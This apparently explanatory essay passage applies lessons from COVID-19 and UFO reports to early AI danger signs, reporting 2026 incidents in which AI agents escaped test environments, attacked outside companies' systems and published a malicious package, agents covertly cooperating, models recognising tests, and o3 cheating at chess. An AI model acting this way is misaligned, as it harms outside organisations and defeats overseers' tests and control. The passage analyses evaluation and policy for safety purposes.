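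Explained cases are the easier ones, so these limits may not hold for the unexplained ones, though most of those lacked data. The limits apply to the probability for each report, so they can't rule out a single extraordinary object among thousands. But before anyone examines a particular video, the chance that it shows such an object is very low.

Thomas's other argument was that well-informed people seemed alarmed. In 2020, China's decision to quarantine 60 million people was strong evidence that the disease was serious, because no government would do so much damage to its own economy over a mild one. The American politicians and journalists who took UFOs seriously in 2021 risked far less, and many of them were reacting to the same few Navy videos, so their interest would have been nearly as likely if every object had been a balloon.

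Doubt is a bias only when it exceeds what the base rate and the evidence justify. Thomas's friends doubted too much in February 2020, and so did the officials who left nobody collecting UFO reports after 1969. Someone who thinks the videos probably show balloons but still wants the Navy to keep better records makes neither mistake. Thomas prepared for the pandemic by buying masks and tinned tuna, which were cheap and would have been useful if the worst had happened. Nobody knows how to prepare for alien visitors, but a sensor that records an object's range would help to identify drones and prevent collisions even if there are no aliens.

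## 2025 and 2026: reading early signs of danger from advanced AI

The early evidence of danger from advanced AI is also ambiguous. Researchers have reported experiments in which AI models deceived people, cheated or ignored instructions. In 2026, models from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Each of these incidents could mean that developers are losing control of their models, or only that somebody set up a test badly.

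### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in useless or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. In July 2026 a UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also warned in its *Preliminary Report* that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

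This is the familiar choice between false alarms and misses, but AI tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. As an invented example, suppose a safe model always passes a safety test, and a dangerous model that can't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of what they were. If the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, it passes 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a pass cuts the odds by less than a fifth. A clean result can therefore become almost as uninformative as the lack of "clear evidence" was in January 2020.

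### Whether to demand proof first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Unprecedented harms also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth flight in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, since a shuttle that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of completing all nine.

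Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering the most advanced models with a government, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and Canada had each adopted one. The Navy's 2019 reporting procedure was also a process rule.

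They mainly criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues. Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose, which is a reason to check its argument but not to reject it. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence about risks for "highly committal" policies. Like their critics, they also favour incident reporting, so the two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

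The case for evidence first has three good arguments behind it:

- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say that nobody has past data with which to calibrate an estimate of catastrophic AI risk. The threshold rule needs a probability, and someone free to choose any number can justify any policy.
- Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants regulators to measure the risk that AI adds to existing computer systems. This is the right quantity, since M in the threshold rule counts only the harm that a measure would prevent. If a novice could learn the same thing from a search engine, restricting a chatbot prevents little.
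- Early rules may measure the wrong thing. Some proposals pick out models by the computing power used to train them, which Casper and colleagues admit can be a poor guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, so compulsory assessments could produce reassuring documents that deserve little trust.

These arguments are strong objections to costly measures that are hard to undo. The first also applies to waiting, though, because a government that does nothing is still acting on a guess about the probability. They are all weak objections to compulsory incident reporting, which costs little and would help supply the data that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

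### Scheming and the chimpanzees

Much of the early evidence concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The institute is a government body that tests AI models.

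A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which thrilled researchers. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's trainers had been cueing the right answers without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

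Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory, and language that overstates the results. In one often-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. The story is seldom told with the detail that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the web browsing. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Models that simply follow instructions would be about as likely to do this as models that scheme, so the result's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

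The critics also point out that most of these papers come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who expect very powerful AI soon. The studies are therefore less independent than their number suggests. Casper and colleagues describe an opposite bias from company money and secrecy. Both groups are probably right, and the two biases don't cancel out.

Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the danger. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. Their criticism applies most to claims about how often models would scheme unprompted. A single case can still prove that a behavior is possible, if the researcher publishes the prompts.

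### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that several of OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together beforehand.

Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that, in 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of the exercise.

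In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their task. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Several findings had changed the company's mind:

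- When researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Other copies of the same model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much likelier to read it as coming from a real system.
- In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

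Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. It regards the behaviour as a worse case of known faults, not a new kind of danger. It also admitted that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The other two models in the July announcement behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. An unnamed research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic singled this out as the behaviour it most wanted to see, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But when the company reran the episode, the model carried on attacking in most attempts, so the good outcome may have been luck. This suggests that reassuring anecdotes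 can mislead, as well as the alarming ones that Summerfield and colleagues had warned about.

Outsiders disagree about how much all this matters. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, treats the break-ins mainly as containment failures that ordinary security practice should have prevented. Analysts at Constellation Research noted that the models had acted on prompts, and one joked that Anthropic was boasting. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, was more alarmed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said in September that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Anthropic's findings do not support the last two claims for its own models, so Bengio's list fits the industry as a whole better than it fits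 any single incident.

Poor containment is only part of the explanation. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened if the test environments had been isolated, but the lack of isolation doesn't explain what the models did once they had access. Misconfiguration explains even less of another case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it access.

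It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that its targets were real, and the company's analysis of the model's internal workings offers only weak evidence that it did. The simulated reruns are also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated, and this time they were correct.

As with the origin of COVID-19, officials can take precautions that suit either explanation before they know which is right. Isolating test networks makes sense whether the models were fooled or reckless. The explanation still matters for deciding what else to do, because a reckless model would remain dangerous wherever nobody can cut its network connection.

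### Precautions against what nobody can rule out

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, ASL-3, which adds protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed the standard but "could not rule out the need" for it. The company had expected this uncertainty, and it explained that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before they became necessary.

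This reverses the burden of proof, as the Independent Panel and the UK Inquiry recommended for new viruses. It was a good decision by the threshold rule, because a false alarm meant some extra engineering and some refusals of harmless questions, while a miss could have helped someone build a weapon. Nobody can ever completely rule out a catastrophe, so the rule works here only because the step was small.

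Other companies made similar choices. By November 2025 three leading developers had applied enhanced safeguards, according to an update to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But each company set its own thresholds and could change them. While Anthropic was activating ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company was retreating from earlier promises. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its promise to stop training stronger models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It promised regular public risk reports instead.

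METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of the first report, which judged the catastrophic risk from AI automating research to be very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

Governments have since begun to intervene before release. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government then had OpenAI limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to selected partners while officials assessed it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The White House later announced a framework for such assessments but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which results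 would delay a model's release.

These rules mainly concern release to the public, but the break-ins happened during testing, when testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. However well the 2025 precautions worked for customers, they could not have prevented the break-ins.

### Is this February 2020 again?

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when most people dismissed the virus, and argued that they were now dismissing AI in the same way. He focused on work more than catastrophe, claiming that AI had transformed programming and would soon do the same to other office jobs. The essay spread widely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Shumer gave no data to support his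 claims about how reliably new models could write software.

The comparison between COVID-19 and AI is weakest on how they spread. A virus spreads without anyone choosing it, but a company has to decide to train a model and an employer has to decide to use it. AI also brings benefits, so slowing it would mean losing some of them even if the danger is real, whereas nobody loses anything when an outbreak ends. In February 2020 epidemiologists could estimate a reproduction number and roughly predict what would follow from it, but nobody has an equivalent number for AI. Shumer also sells AI products, so the alarm helped his business.

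Shumer's reasoning was sounder, since friends' calm is no better evidence about AI than it was about the virus. Shumer's advice was also modest. Learning to use the tools and saving some money, like buying masks and tinned tuna, are worth doing even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger visible before it arrives. Some campaigners for an immediate halt to more powerful AI think it is unwise to rely on one. In their view, a useful warning shot has to come early enough, be sudden, shocking and surprising, be obviously caused by AI, and turn opinion against building stronger systems, and somebody has to have a policy ready.

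The AI incidents most likely to serve as a warning each fall short in some way. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, since they still can't say how COVID-19 began. An AI attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but the natural response would be to buy AI defences. Past attacks also suggest that people react more to inconvenience than to technical skill. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people abroad remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline didn't reach the pipeline's controls, but it led to queues for petrol and a White House response.

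If each of the seven conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be only about 8% (0.7⁷). That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions aren't independent (a truly shocking event is also more likely to be sudden and surprising) and there may be many events. With ten events at 8% each, the chance that at least one met all seven conditions would be better than even.

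History offers some evidence on which alarms lead to international agreements:

| Event | Harm across borders | What was ready beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No | A UN nuclear agency | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | A UN forum and substitute chemicals | Binding protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Yes | The same nuclear agency, with experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted | Two treaties within five months |
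| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | The WHO, but no agreed remedy | Treaty adopted in 2025, still not open for signature |

These cases suggest five helpful conditions: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with shared interests, and a ready solution. The list is plausible, but a few famous cases can't establish it, especially since anyone compiling it already knows how each case ended.

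The cause of the 2026 break-ins was unusually clear because the developers identified their own models as responsible. But the break-ins disrupted few people's lives, and members of Congress relied mainly on company reports when they demanded action. There is also no institution ready to respond. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence for governments, and its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027. That schedule is useful for building agreement but slow for responding to an emergency.

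### What carries over

Some of the features that earlier sections compared across the virus and the sightings apply to AI more than others. No AI catastrophe has happened that could test the comparison, so the judgements below are inferences.

The COVID-19 lesson that a threat grows while institutions wait applies only partly to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year to late 2025, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from less than 10 minutes of a programmer's work to about half an hour. That is a doubling about every seven and a half months, whereas a virus that doubles every three days grows more in a week than task length did in that year. Task length also doesn't measure harm, so nobody knows how quickly M is rising. Delay could still do harm because some steps are irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work,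 can't recall them.

Late detection is a closer match. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, until August. Its first search had missed that set of records, much as NORAD had missed four balloons. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. That is good evidence that its past tests included no other incident as serious, but with the same lag, a more harmful model could have done months of damage before anyone looked.

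The problem of interested parties holding the data carries over almost completely. The developers own the models and records, and they decide what to search and what to publish. Developers can still be honest under these conditions. Anthropic's second account was harsher on its own model than the first, although it also supported the company's call for a coordinated slowdown. The UK institute's August report provided outside evidence, as the infected travellers did in January 2020. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its incidents and talk freely to its staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports questions about how independent an investigator with an employee's access can be. Less access would be worse, since METR has already shown it will say when a company's evidence falls short. No findings from the investigation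 appear to have been published by early December.

AI researchers probably face less stigma for reporting danger than pilots or doctors in Wuhan did. Those who report alarming behaviour in AI models get attention, and the press adds science-fiction references. This encourages careless reports, as it did in New Jersey. Engineers inside companies may instead be discouraged from reporting, because writing down a danger creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Whistleblower protection would help them report, and better experiments would help reduce careless reports.

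Past errors already influence how people read early signs of danger from AI, and each side cites a different one. Summerfield and colleagues cite a field that fooled itself about apes, while Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and climate change, where companies used doubt to delay action. Each comparison is a fair warning about a particular mistake, but neither changes the probability that a given model is dangerous. Anthropic has also responded to its latest miss by adding tests that closely resemble the incidents it failed to foresee. These tests will probably catch the same failure if it happens again, but the next failure may look different.

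The biggest difference is that AI investigators can repeat a test. The Navy can't replay the encounter of 2004, and nobody can rerun the first weeks in Wuhan. Anthropic could restart its model in the middle of an incident, change one piece of evidence and see what the model did. It published the record of the Mythos 5 case so that others could analyse it, though outsiders can't rerun that model without its safeguards unless the company lets them. Repeat tests can distinguish between explanations that a single observation can't, and they take fewer resources than almost any other response. But a model may recognise a staged copy, and newer models may behave differently. If people are still arguing in five years about why these models attacked real systems, the most likely reason will be that nobody with access ran the tests or published the results.
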